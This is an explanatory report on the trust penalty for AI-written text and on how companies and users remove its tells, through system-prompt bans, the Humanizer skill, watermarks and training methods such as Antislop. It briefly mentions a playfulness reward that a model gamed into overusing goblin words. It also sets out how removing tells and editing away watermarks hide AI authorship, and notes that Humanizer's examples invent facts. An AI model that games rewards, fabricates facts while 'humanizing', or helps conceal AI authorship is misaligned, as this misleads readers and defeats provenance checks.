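The Debrief describes an experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts about health. An AI label made accurate posts seem less credible but often made false ones seem more credible, so readers weren't simply taking the label to mean that the text was worse.

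Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 effects from experiments with 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of d = −0.21. They expect a new study to find an effect between −1.20 and 0.78, which could mean anything from strong dislike to clear preference. The average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. Most of these experiments concerned algorithms and other systems, in settings such as finance and health, so they are weak evidence about prose. Still, the decline in aversion makes it risky to assume that a penalty measured in 2023 will last.

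For now, the penalty for using AI looks small but fairly consistent for creative work. The loss of trust looks larger when someone uses AI for a job they were supposed to do themselves. People who write to persuade have much less reason to worry about an AI label.

### Accusations and sanctions

Schilke and Reimann found one outcome worse than disclosing AI use: having someone else reveal it. This gives a person who has used AI an awkward choice. Let D be the trust lost by disclosing, E the trust lost if somebody else exposes the writer, and q the chance of exposure. Silence costs less on average when

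q × E < D

If disclosing AI use carries an 18% penalty and being exposed carries, say, a 30% penalty, silence is the better choice on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 60%. Removing the tells of AI writing lowers that chance, which makes silence more attractive even to people who would have disclosed. People who never used AI have nothing to disclose, but a false accusation can bring them a penalty similar to that of exposure. Avoiding the best-known tells is one of the few ways they can protect themselves in advance.

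Brands have faced such accusations in public. The Fever, a professional basketball team, drew complaints like those Drucker reported about Nike's em dash, though neither post proves that its author used AI. Front Office Sports quotes the team's post, which included the lines "Because this team doesn't break. This team doesn't quit." One user asked the team to stop using AI for "writing a few simple sentences" and called it "tacky". When the article appeared, that reply had 1,200 likes from 21,000 views, while the team's post had 689 likes from 1.2 million. People who open the replies may be keener to criticize a post than the rest of its audience, but a marketing department would still notice those numbers.

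Accusations are rarer in book reviews. Dibia collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and had a language model score how strongly each reviewer suspected AI authorship. Only 4.4% of the reviews showed clear suspicion. The share was 35.1% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and no more than 6% in any other category. These were the critical reviews that other customers had found most helpful, so suspicion is probably less common among readers in general.

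Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as text "filled with GPT responses" or an author who seemed not to exist. Others used "AI-generated" as shorthand for generic or shallow writing. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained much more about thin content than other critics did. For a disappointed reader, calling a text AI-generated can be nearly the same as calling it bad. Someone who edits a manuscript in response may therefore both improve the prose and avoid a penalty for seeming to use AI, without knowing which mattered more.

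Formal sanctions tend to require stronger evidence than writing style. In May 2026 arXiv, the repository where scientists post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. After the ban, they must have a paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before they can post it. Researchers may still use language models, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes. 404 Media quotes Thomas Dietterich of arXiv as asking for "incontrovertible evidence", such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. Under that standard, em dashes alone wouldn't justify a ban, and removing them wouldn't protect an author who submitted false citations.

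The rule therefore rewards authors for checking their references, but it may also encourage some to make their prose look less like AI text. According to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), research integrity experts support the ban but doubt that anyone can enforce it at scale. If moderators can examine only some papers closely, an author may want to avoid a style that could get a paper selected.

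### What companies gain by removing tells

Companies want their models to write better prose because users complain about bad prose, as they did with GPT-5.1. Their customers' other motives also matter to them, since a person who wants to avoid suspicion of using AI, for good or bad reasons, will prefer a model whose text needs less disguising.

Preference rankings are a less reliable source of pressure. A rater who compares two answers sees one or two em dashes and may like them. The same person gets irritated only after reading many answers built the same way. Ordinary pairwise comparison can't capture this, because the rater judges one pair at a time. This may explain why a company can add dashes because users like them and later find that users are tired of them. Once a tell is well known, however, raters can recognize it in a single answer. The apparent dislike of "nuanced" in Juzek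 and Ward's second experiment may be an early case.

cmart doubts that Claude's style is simply what most people prefer, since centuries of competition for readers didn't push human writing in that direction. The same post predicts that the market will make Anthropic tone the style down, and suggests that Claude Fable may already show less of it than earlier models. That is one reader's impression, but it describes the commercial pressure well. Readers who are tired of a style may be few, yet they include editors and other people who decide what gets published.

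### The watermark that OpenAI held back

The best evidence that users want more than good prose comes from a watermarking tool that OpenAI chose not to release. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had a tool for watermarking ChatGPT's text and software to detect the mark. The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* relays the Journal's account of why the company was worried: in an internal survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had such a watermark.

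Google's test on Gemini suggests that a watermark needn't make answers worse for readers, so people who objected to OpenAI's probably didn't want software to identify the text. The survey can't distinguish students who planned to cheat from honest users who feared a false accusation or a penalty for permitted use. It also recorded what people said they would do, which is often more drastic than what they actually do.

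The wider public had a different view. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the same newspaper report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2024). The two views are compatible because detection disadvantages people who write with ChatGPT but can benefit everyone who reads, and many people do both.

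OpenAI has since partly changed its decision. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), published on 5 October, announced a text watermark in response to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. The company called the technology early and said that it had "significant limitations". Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that the watermark applies to ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex within the EU, that developers who build on OpenAI's models can opt in, and that OpenAI's own tests showed editing can weaken the mark. According to Sharma (2026), in *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark*, the rollout was due over the following weeks, and the watermark is also harder to detect in short texts. Researchers get access to the detector first, so teachers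 can't yet use it to check essays.

*Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models launched in the EU after 2 August wherever it offers Claude, including outside the EU. It warns that a press release drafted by a person and only cleaned up by Claude could also carry the mark. This is another form of the penalty problem, because a reader who sees the mark may wrongly conclude that Claude did the thinking when it only produced the final wording.

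If OpenAI worried in 2024 that users would leave for a rival whose text wasn't watermarked, the law largely removes that worry inside the EU, because every provider there has the same duty to mark its text. Elsewhere, companies still have that reason not to watermark. This would explain why OpenAI limited the default watermark to the EU, though the company describes the limit as a phased approach to an immature technology.

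### Reasons to keep AI text recognizable

A watermark lets a company remove the signs of AI writing that annoy readers while keeping a way to identify the text. Being able to identify it matters partly for trust. If people lose more trust when they're caught using AI than when they disclose it, a company whose product makes AI use easy to hide may share the blame when someone is caught.

Companies also need to recognize machine text for their own training. OpenAI could filter goblin references out of its training data because creature words are easy to search for. If a model had no conspicuous habits, its developers couldn't use this crude filter on reused answers or text collected from the web. A watermark could identify a company's own output instead, if nobody had edited the text heavily. It would help with a competitor's output only if the companies shared their detectors.

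Another reason for a company to keep its model's style recognizable is to detect distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. cmart thinks Kimi K3, another company's model, sounds like Claude because its developers trained it partly on Claude's output. cmart also speculates that some people at Anthropic might want Claude to stay distinctive so that they can notice such copying. cmart counts this among the wilder conjectures, and there is no evidence that Anthropic chose the style for that purpose.

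### Sounding human and claiming to be human

A model can write like a person without anyone claiming that a person wrote the text. Fewer dashes and more varied sentences make prose sound human, but the text can still carry a label or watermark, or appear in a chat window marked "AI". Saying that a person wrote it is a factual claim, which can be a lie. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, the stories were the same in every condition, so the name "J. Taylor" was the only false claim.

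Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the January 2026 document that sets out how the model should behave, lets businesses give Claude another name and personality. Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but that rule doesn't require it to sound like a machine.

Such a rule covers only what the model tells the user, so it can't govern what the user does with the text afterwards. If a user asks for a cover letter in a natural voice, Claude doesn't lie by writing one, and the employer who receives it can't ask Claude anything. Any claim of human authorship comes from the applicant, usually implied by the signature.

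Leaving out the author's name can be nearly as effective as giving a false one. Todasco and Cesare asked participants how long the author had spent on the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes for J. Taylor, 6 minutes for Claude and 75 minutes when there was no author line. The difference between the human name and no name was not statistically significant (p = 0.063), while both estimates were far above the one for Claude. Most readers who saw no author line apparently assumed that a person had worked on the story for an hour or so.

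## Removing tells by instruction

A user who is tired of em dashes can ask ChatGPT to stop using them. Companies do much the same when they put style rules in a system prompt. An instruction requires almost no effort to write and takes effect immediately, but it doesn't retrain the model, so the old habit can return wherever the instruction is missing.

### Why a ban on one mark kept failing

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from the numbers it learned in training and all the text so far, including the system prompt and the user's request. Adding "do not use em dashes" to that text changes the probabilities but not the numbers learned in training.

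An instruction usually makes a token less likely without ruling it out, which may be one reason why bans on the dash failed for so long. Suppose a long answer has 60 places where a dash would fit, and the model uses one in 10% of them, or six per answer. If a ban cuts the probability to 1%, the average falls to 0.6 dashes per answer, a reduction of 90%. But the chance of at least one dash is still

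1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45

so the user would catch the model breaking the rule in nearly half of its answers. To get that below 5%, the probability at each place would have to be less than one in a thousand. A dash is also easy to spot. Someone who asks for "a natural tone" may never notice when the model falls short.

In November 2025 Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would now avoid em dashes if users told it to in their custom instructions, saved text that applies to all their conversations. ChatGPT had previously ignored such requests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. Since the request itself hadn't changed, the improvement must have come from the model or from something OpenAI placed around it.

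The change Altman announced affected only users who told ChatGPT not to use dashes. It therefore can't explain why ChatGPT used so few of them in *The Economist*'s study eight months later, unless the people running that study had given it that instruction.

### Rules that users write

Some users ban whole sentence patterns. In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, Branwen describes writing system prompts for three chatbots with the chatbots' help, and testing each on a very short story, "How My Aunt Became Ming the Merciless". Early drafts from Google's Gemini 3 had lines such as "The transformation was not biological; it was geological." Branwen banned "It was not X, but Y" and "No X, no Y—just Z", and told the model to describe what is present instead of what is absent.

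Gemini's final story contains neither pattern, but it keeps much of the early draft's imagery. In the early draft, the aunt's warmth "calcified" and she moved in "a linear translation across the linoleum". In the final one, her amygdala calcifies and she "translated across the linoleum". The new sentences are structured differently but still sound like the same writer. Branwen also gave feedback and changed other parts of the prompt between drafts, so the ban may not be the only reason the sentence patterns disappeared.

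ChatGPT allowed only 1,500 characters of instructions, too few to include Branwen's rules about these patterns, and the patterns kept appearing in GPT-5's default output. Claude's prompt did ban them, and Branwen thought Claude's story was probably the most acceptable of the three. This is weak evidence about the ban's effect, because the models differed as well as the prompts. Branwen concludes that the prompts "don't not seem to work" and wishes for a better way to measure them.

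Such prompts can also make a model's responses worse. Branwen investigated a complaint that Claude 4 models couldn't do even simple copyediting. The user had pasted in an old system prompt written for ChatGPT, and it made Claude respond with almost nothing.

### Humanizer

Other users rely on rules someone else wrote. Siqi Chen's Humanizer is a *skill*, a file of instructions that an AI agent loads when a task requires it. It was written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and is based on Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's repository to 18 January 2026. Three days later, Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026), relaying a report by Ars Technica, described the Wikipedia volunteers' work as "now being weaponized" to make AI sound less like AI.

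Nous Research later included the skill in its product Hermes Agent, which installs it by default. Chen's *Humanizer* (version 2.5.1) lists 34 patterns, most with a short description of the problem and an example passage before and after editing. The agent is supposed to load the list when a user asks it to "humanize" a text, and to apply it to documents it writes, such as release notes. If the user supplies a sample of their writing, the agent tries to match it.

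Many of the edits would improve anyone's prose, such as replacing "serves as" with "is", or "in order to achieve this goal" with "to achieve this". Others are useful only for hiding that AI wrote the text. One entry has the agent remove the hyphens from phrases like "high-quality, data-driven report", on the grounds that people rarely hyphenate so consistently.

A more serious problem is in the examples themselves. This is one of them, shortened and partly paraphrased:

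- **Before:** "Experts believe it plays a crucial role in the regional ecosystem."
- **After:** In 2019 a survey by the Chinese Academy of Sciences found several kinds of fish that live only in this river.

The second version is better writing, but it mentions a fish and a survey that aren't in the original passage. Several other examples also add facts, including a company's founding date and the opening of three IT parks. An editor could look up such facts, but a model that imitates the examples without looking anything up would have to invent them, even though the skill also includes an instruction to preserve the text's meaning.

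Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting best practices*, recommends examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer Claude's tone, but warns that Claude can pick up unintended patterns from them. If that happened while Claude was removing signs of AI writing, it could replace a vague claim that a reader might have questioned with a precise, false one. That would be worse than what Wikipedia's editors feared when they asked people not to remove these signs while leaving invented facts in place.

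### What Anthropic tells Claude to avoid

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat apps, including versions going back to July 2024. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), Willison, a developer, calls Anthropic the only major AI lab to do so. Its archive is therefore the best public record of how a company uses instructions to remove tells. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Willison suggests reading such a prompt as "a detailed list of all of the things the model used to do".

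Claude's system prompt in August 2024 told it to answer without filler like "Certainly!", "Of course!" or "Absolutely!", and never to begin with "Certainly" (Willison, 2024). The prompts for Claude 4 had a related rule against opening with praise for the user's question, which Anthropic dropped later in 2025. Those dates come from *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts* (jsynowiec), an AI-generated comparison that its publisher hasn't fully checked.

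The software writer Drew Breunig calls rules of this kind *hot-fixes*, meaning temporary repairs used until the company can make a more thorough one. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, found that all the hot-fixes in Claude 3.7's prompt were gone from Claude 4's. One had been there to help Claude count the letters in "strawberry". Claude 4 got the answer right without it, so Breunig concluded that training had almost certainly replaced the instruction. That conclusion is reasonable for counting letters, which is easy to check, but less secure for style, because one good answer doesn't show that a habit has gone.

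The rule against "genuinely" shows how hard these removals are to interpret. In February 2026, the prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 included an instruction to avoid saying "genuinely", "honestly" or "straightforward". Anthropic removed the line for Opus 4.7 in April, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the problem. But the line was back on 1 September in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, and by 9 November it was also in the prompt for Opus 5. Training may have removed the habit from Opus 4.7 and the habit may have returned in later models, or Opus 4.7 may still have had it and Anthropic dropped the rule for some other reason.

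Unlike the February version, the September version also gives a reason. According to Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a German page with the prompt in English, Claude is honest by default and can simply make its point, while these modifiers "come off as disingenuous". Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, says the words are a common complaint about Claude's style. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, considers the line another hot-fix, for a habit that Anthropic either found hard to train out or noticed too late.

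OpenAI's instruction to Codex not to talk about goblins and other creatures was also a hotfix. A rule against a subject needs more care than a rule against a punctuation mark, because the subject is sometimes relevant, such as when a programmer is writing a game with goblins in it.

Anthropic's November prompt for Opus 5 goes well beyond single words. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page that also gives the prompt in English, asks Claude to write plainly, "the way a knowledgeable person would talk". It then lists "mannered devices" to avoid:

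- asides between em dashes
- "not X, but Y"
- sentences that use a colon to set up a reveal
- scare quotes around invented labels
- stock phrases such as "worth noting" and "honest caveat"

The first two are among the best-known signs of AI writing, so the rule shows that Anthropic now regards some of the habits in the public stereotype as faults. Anthropic may not have taken them from the stereotype, since its staff could have tired of them independently.

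The prompt breaks its own rule in a passage about an earlier suspension of two Claude models, which has an aside between em dashes. This could matter because Anthropic advises developers that a prompt's formatting style may influence the answer, and that removing Markdown from a prompt can reduce the Markdown in the output. The Fable 5.1 prompt, for example, includes a sample reply to a parent who wants a blue hedgehog on a birthday banner. When Willison sent Claude the same request, the answer repeated the sample almost word for word, including the em dash. Few requests match a sample this exactly, so the influence on ordinary answers must be much weaker.

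### Guidance on "mannered prose"

Anthropic's system prompts don't apply to the API, the programming interface developers use to build Claude into their own products. Developers who want plainer prose have to ask for it themselves, and Anthropic has written an instruction they can use. DAIR.AI Academy's tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1* quotes it in full.

The instruction defines mannered prose as prose that "substitutes metaphor and flourish for direct statement". A mannered writer writes "a dial worth turning" instead of "a parameter worth varying". Such metaphors make readers work harder and bring in connotations the writer didn't choose. The remedy is to use a literal phrase whenever one is available. The instruction also has a short form, "Please remove all mannered prose."

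According to the tutorial, "be concise" only states a goal, while this instruction also specifies which phrases to remove and what to replace them with. It also follows two of Anthropic's general recommendations: explain the reason for a rule, and tell Claude what to do as well as what not to do. The developer guide, for instance, improves on "NEVER use ellipses" by explaining that software will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce an ellipsis. A model given this reason might also avoid other symbols that are awkward to read aloud.

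Yet the instruction's own statement that mannered phrases exist "to display the writer, not to convey the idea" is close to the familiar pattern "it's not X, it's Y". The contrast is useful here because it separates two possible reasons for choosing a phrase, but a model could still copy the pattern where it serves no purpose.

### When a banned habit changes shape

A ban on one word can make its synonyms more common. Suppose that at a certain point in a sentence a model would write "genuinely" 40% of the time, "truly" 20%, "really" 10%, and no adverb at all 30%. If an instruction removed "genuinely" and the other options kept their proportions, then

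new share = old share ÷ (1 − share of the banned word)

"Truly" would rise to 33%, "really" to 17% and no adverb to 50%. The model would use fewer of these adverbs overall, but "truly" would become two-thirds more common, and readers might eventually notice it instead.

Giving a reason may limit this. A model that learns that words like "genuinely" sound insincere has a reason to avoid "truly" as well, which a rule against "genuinely" alone doesn't cover. The September wording is therefore probably better than the February one, although only counts of the synonyms before and after could confirm it.

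Breunig thinks something similar happened with bullet points. The prompt for Claude Fable 5 told the model to write reports and explanations without bullets unless the user asked for a list, and didn't explain why. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", packing curt points into dense paragraphs, and partly blames the rule. If that is right, the instruction removed the bullets but left the structure of a list. Fable 5.1's prompt relaxes the rule by allowing bullets where they help with clarity. It asks for no formatting in friendly or emotional chats, because formatting makes those feel more formal.

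This is a plausible case of displacement, but the evidence is one reader's comparison of prompts and prose. One way to check is to run Fable 5 through the API without the rule. If it still wrote the same dense paragraphs, training would have to be the main cause.

### Instructions that go out of date

Humanizer still lists "delve" as AI vocabulary, although Wikipedia's editors associate the word only with models from 2023 to mid-2024. An outdated entry like this does little harm, but outdated advice on what sounds human can do more. Chen recommends "I genuinely don't know how to feel about this" as a way to give a text some personality, calling it more human than a neutral list of pros and cons. By February 2026, Anthropic was telling Claude not to say "genuinely", so an agent that followed Chen's advice would add a newer tell while removing some old ones.

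The skill also recommends mixing "short punchy sentences" with longer ones, while a separate entry treats dramatic fragments and punchy closing lines as signs of AI writing. A careful writer can follow both, but a model may follow whichever has the more vivid example.

Models also change in how literally they take instructions. Breunig reports that many existing skills "kind of broke" with Fable and Opus 5. One reviewer got terrible slides from Fable with an old presentation skill, and much better ones after deleting a good part of its instructions. Anthropic's developer guide includes a long instruction against bullets and bold text, but warns that Fable 5.1 already formats less than earlier models, so the instruction can remove structure that the content needs.

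In July 2026 Anthropic announced in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar says in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that the newer models do better with less, and that the company now tries to steer them through context instead of rules like "do not do this". The list of mannered devices in the Opus 5 prompt is closer to the older approach, but it belongs to a chat app for the general public, where a habit that irritates millions of readers may justify an explicit ban.

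Tools like Humanizer also make Wikipedia's list less useful for detection. Editors can still use the signs to spot unedited AI text, but their absence is now weaker evidence that a person wrote a page.

### How well instructions work

The published prompts cover Anthropic's website and mobile apps, but not Claude Code or its office agent, Claude Cowork. Even in the apps, Claude receives tool instructions that Anthropic leaves out of the published text. Two people could therefore measure the same version of Claude and get different results if one used the app and the other used the API. A drop in the frequency of "is genuinely" from one version to the next is good evidence of a change in training only if whoever counted it left out the system prompt.

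Few controlled tests of these bans exist. The closest is Freeburg's experiment on em dashes, which used an instruction about Markdown that didn't mention the dash. The instruction nearly eliminated em dashes in Claude Opus 4.6 but reduced them only slightly in GPT-4.1, so a ban that works in Claude may not work in ChatGPT.

To test a ban directly, researchers could send one model the same requests through the API, with and without the ban, and count the banned feature in both sets of answers. They would also have to count the likely replacements, because otherwise a ban that turned every "genuinely" into "truly" would look like a complete success.

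## Removing tells by training

Training changes the model itself, so unlike an instruction, it affects every product built on the model. A developer can change the examples a model imitates or the outputs it is rewarded for, or train on the exact word where an unwanted phrase begins. Researchers have published detailed work on each approach, but the large companies have disclosed little about which ones they use.

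### Changing the examples

The simplest method is to filter the training data. A developer who wants less "delve" searches the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning, deletes or rewrites the ones that contain the word, and trains on the edited set. OpenAI did this with creature words when it removed the goblin reward.

Rewriting training examples that contain a tell should work better than deleting them. If a model already favours "intricate" after pre-training, deleting the examples that contain the word only stops the habit from getting stronger. A rewritten example has a different word where the model would probably have written "intricate", so training on it lowers the probability of "intricate" there.

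Filtering is easy for a rare word like "goblin" and harder for a sentence pattern. Peng and colleagues classified model-written "not X, but Y" sentences in Mandarin and judged the contrast unnecessary in only about half of them, so a filter that deleted every such sentence would also delete many good ones.

A developer can also replace the examples with better writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared chatbots with writers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes. Both wrote passages of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. At first, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had only a prompt with instructions and examples. The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of each of 30 authors.

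Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the better one. The 28 expert readers had the same kind of training as the writers, and 516 other readers had a college education. This is roughly how often each group chose the AI passage, with the figures for prompted AI worked back from the published odds ratios:

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
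|---|---|---|
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to detect. The AI detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91% and 0%, respectively.

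Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose passages that Pangram more confidently classed as AI. The stylistic features the researchers measured, chiefly cliché density, accounted for 16.4% of that relationship. Most of it therefore came from something else, so a developer who removed only the clichés would probably not have got the same result.

This result is strong evidence that language models don't inevitably write in the usual chatbot style. It is less useful as a recipe for a general chatbot, because each fine-tuned model learned to sound like one novelist, such as Han Kang, and that style wouldn't suit an answer to a tax question. The passages were also short, and a model would have far more room to repeat itself in a whole novel. But the method is cheap enough for an individual to use, since training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of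 $81.

### Rewarding the edited version

Editors can teach a model what to avoid without anyone writing a list of tells. An editor improves a paragraph that a model wrote, and the two versions become a training pair. A reward model then learns to give the edited version, e, a higher score than the unedited one, u. The usual way is to minimize

loss = ln(1 + e^−(r(e) − r(u)))

where r is the score and the first e on the right is the mathematical constant. If both versions get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the edited version scores two points higher, the loss is only 0.13. After training on many pairs, the reward model can score paragraphs that no editor has seen.

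The two versions in an edited pair say nearly the same thing, so they differ mostly in the writing. This is an advantage over ordinary preference data, where a rater comparing two separate answers may choose one because it is more accurate, and training then rewards the model for whatever phrases that answer happened to contain.

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu built reward models of this kind in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025). They collected 4,729 judgments of writing quality from earlier research and found that leading language models barely beat chance at predicting them. Their own reward model got 74% right. They then had a language model write several revisions of a draft and used the reward model to choose among them. Nine experienced writers preferred its choices 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point.

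In that test, the reward model only chose among finished texts. Using it as the reward signal in reinforcement learning is riskier, because the model being trained can learn wording that scores well for reasons the editors didn't intend. OpenAI's reward for playfulness produced the goblins this way.

### Scoring answers against written rules

A third method starts with a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should and shouldn't do. In its technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a version in which the model grades its own answers. Kimi K2 writes several answers to a request, a copy of the model compares them in pairs against the rubric, and the results become the reward. One of the rubric's two style rules is that an answer must not open with praise for the user or the question, which the Claude 4 system prompts also forbade. The other is that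 an answer must not explain why it is good.

A rubric teaches nothing about a tell, however, if every answer in a comparison contains it. Suppose 95% of a model's answers open with praise and the model writes eight answers to each request. The chance that all eight do so is

0.95^8 ≈ 0.66

so in about two-thirds of cases the rule can't separate a better answer from a worse one. The strongest habits are thus the slowest to train away at first. One remedy is to use an instruction to make the model produce some answers without the habit, and then reward those.

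The critic may also favor unneeded contrasts, as Peng and colleagues found several reward models and chatbot judges do. If the rubric asked only for "clear, engaging prose", such a critic could reward the pattern readers complain about, so a specific rule against it is safer.

### Training on the word where a phrase begins

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, developed a method that works on much smaller units than a whole answer. "Slop" is their word for phrases that models repeat until readers recognize them. The process is mostly automatic:

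1. A model writes 2,000 pieces in response to creative writing prompts from Reddit.
2. Software counts its words and its two- and three-word phrases, leaving out very common words, and calculates each one's rate ratio against human writing.
3. The most overused items go on a ban list.
4. The model writes again while a program watches for banned items. When one appears, the program goes back to its first token, makes that token less likely and has the model choose again.
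5. Each of these corrections becomes a training example, with the text so far, the rejected token and several plausible alternatives.
6. The model trains on the examples, after which it can write without the program.

Step 2 finds tells whether or not the public has noticed them. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as human writers did. It used "heart hammered ribs", a reduced form of phrases like "her heart hammered against her ribs", 1,192 times as often. The notorious "it's not X, it's Y" was at most 6.3 times as common in the models tested as in human writing. The two larger ratios are partly due to how rare the items are in human text, since hardly anyone names a character Elara. The human sample for phrases consisted of Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books, so a list made this way suits fiction better than office email.

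The program in step 4 is called the Antislop Sampler. It reduces the probability of the first token by a factor that depends on a strength setting, s, between 0 and 1:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

At a strength of s = 0.1, the token becomes ten times less likely, and at s = 0.5 it becomes 100,000 times less likely. Below full strength, a banned word can still appear if the context makes it very likely, so a user who asks for an essay about tapestries can still get the word "tapestry". A simpler program that bans single tokens can't make such exceptions. If the model spells "catatonic" as "cat" plus "atonic", banning the first token also rules out every other word that starts with it.

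The sampler makes the model write 69% to 96% more slowly, because it keeps going back. Paech and colleagues therefore used its corrections for training, with a method they call Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO). It adjusts the scores, or *logits*, that the model gives to possible next tokens. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. For each plausible alternative, the main part of the loss is

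ln(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where Δ is the alternative's logit minus the rejected token's, and m is the lead that the alternative is supposed to reach. Once it has that lead, the training stops pushing. Two further terms penalize side effects. One lets the rejected token and its alternatives move a certain distance before it holds them back, and the other keeps the logits of all other tokens close to where they started.

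### What one update does

One of Paech and colleagues' examples is a story that begins "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected continuation is "Elara", and the preferred ones are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". Suppose the model originally gives "Elara" a probability of 60% and each preferred name 5%. "Elena", a similar name that isn't in the training example, has 8%. If training lowers Elara's logit by 3, raises each preferred name's by 1 and leaves the rest alone, the probabilities become:

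| Next word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Elara | 60% | 3.9% |
| Madelyne, Nadia, Freya, Isolde | 5% each | 17.6% each |
| Elena | 8% | 10.3% |
| Anything else | 12% | 15.5% |

Most of the probability taken from "Elara" goes to the four preferred names, but "Elena" also becomes more common although nothing in the training favoured it, just as synonyms can when an instruction bans a word. If "Freya" had been the only preferred name and the logits had moved by the same amounts, its share would have risen to 26%. After enough similar examples, "Freya" could become as overused as "Elara" was. This is a good reason to train on several alternatives at once.

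Training against a longer phrase also affects other phrases, because it acts on the first token. Suppose that after "Her" a model writes "voice" 20% of the time, and follows it with "barely above a whisper" in 30% of those cases, giving the whole phrase a probability of 6%. If training cuts "voice" to 5%, the phrase falls to 1.5%, but "Her voice cracked" also becomes a quarter as likely, though nobody objected to it. "She spoke in a whisper" starts with a different word and may become more common. For "it's not X, it's Y", the first token may be just "It", which a model can hardly avoid using.

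### How well it works

To compare the methods, Paech and colleagues applied them to Gemma with lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 banned patterns. The sampler eliminated the patterns. FTPO removed 83% to 92% of them and kept the writing-quality score within 1% of the original model's. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a standard form of preference training, removed 80% to 82% using the same examples, but quality fell by 6 to 15 points out of 100. Banning single tokens did the most damage, lowering the quality score to 28 with the longest list. The damaged models' output was repetitive, contained spelling and grammar mistakes, and became incoherent.

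DPO also reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary, and did more harm as the list grew. With FTPO, variety stayed between 95% and 102% of its original level. FTPO's scores on mathematics and general knowledge tests stayed within 1% to 3% of the original, while DPO's fell by 2% to 5%. A developer can therefore remove thousands of tells from an open model without making its prose obviously worse, but the result depends heavily on the training method.

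The evaluation may slightly overstate the success, for two reasons. AI judges, mainly GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the writing quality, and they may share some of the biases that make models overuse these phrases. The suppression rate also counts only the patterns on the ban list, so a model that replaced "voice barely above a whisper" with a new cliché would still get full credit for removing the old one.

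### What the large companies have said

OpenAI's account of the goblins remains the clearest explanation by a large company of how it trained a tell away. Altman's November 2025 announcement about em dashes didn't describe the training.

GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 95% less often than GPT-5 did, according to *AI Tells* (2026), a study by the marketing firm Graphite. OpenAI has not published an explanation of the drop comparable to its account of the goblins. It may have given lower rewards to responses with em dashes, filtered them out of training examples, trained for some other quality that happened to reduce them, or combined these methods.

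Anthropic has partly explained changes in Claude's prose. Its *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) says that this model and Opus 5.5 write "more clearly than our previous generation of models". The sentence is in a paragraph about collaboration, and it doesn't mention punctuation or training. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's guide for developers moving from Opus 5, opens with a summary of the differences between the two models, which includes progress updates, frontend design and pasted text but not prose style.

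The more useful explanation comes from Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays what he said the day after Opus 5.5's release. Many users thought Opus 4.6 was the last Claude model to write well. Kernion said later models had more training in mathematics and code, and a lot of practice writing technical explanations for other AI models. They learned to write for readers with a far larger working memory than people have, and their prose became so dense that human readers struggled with it.

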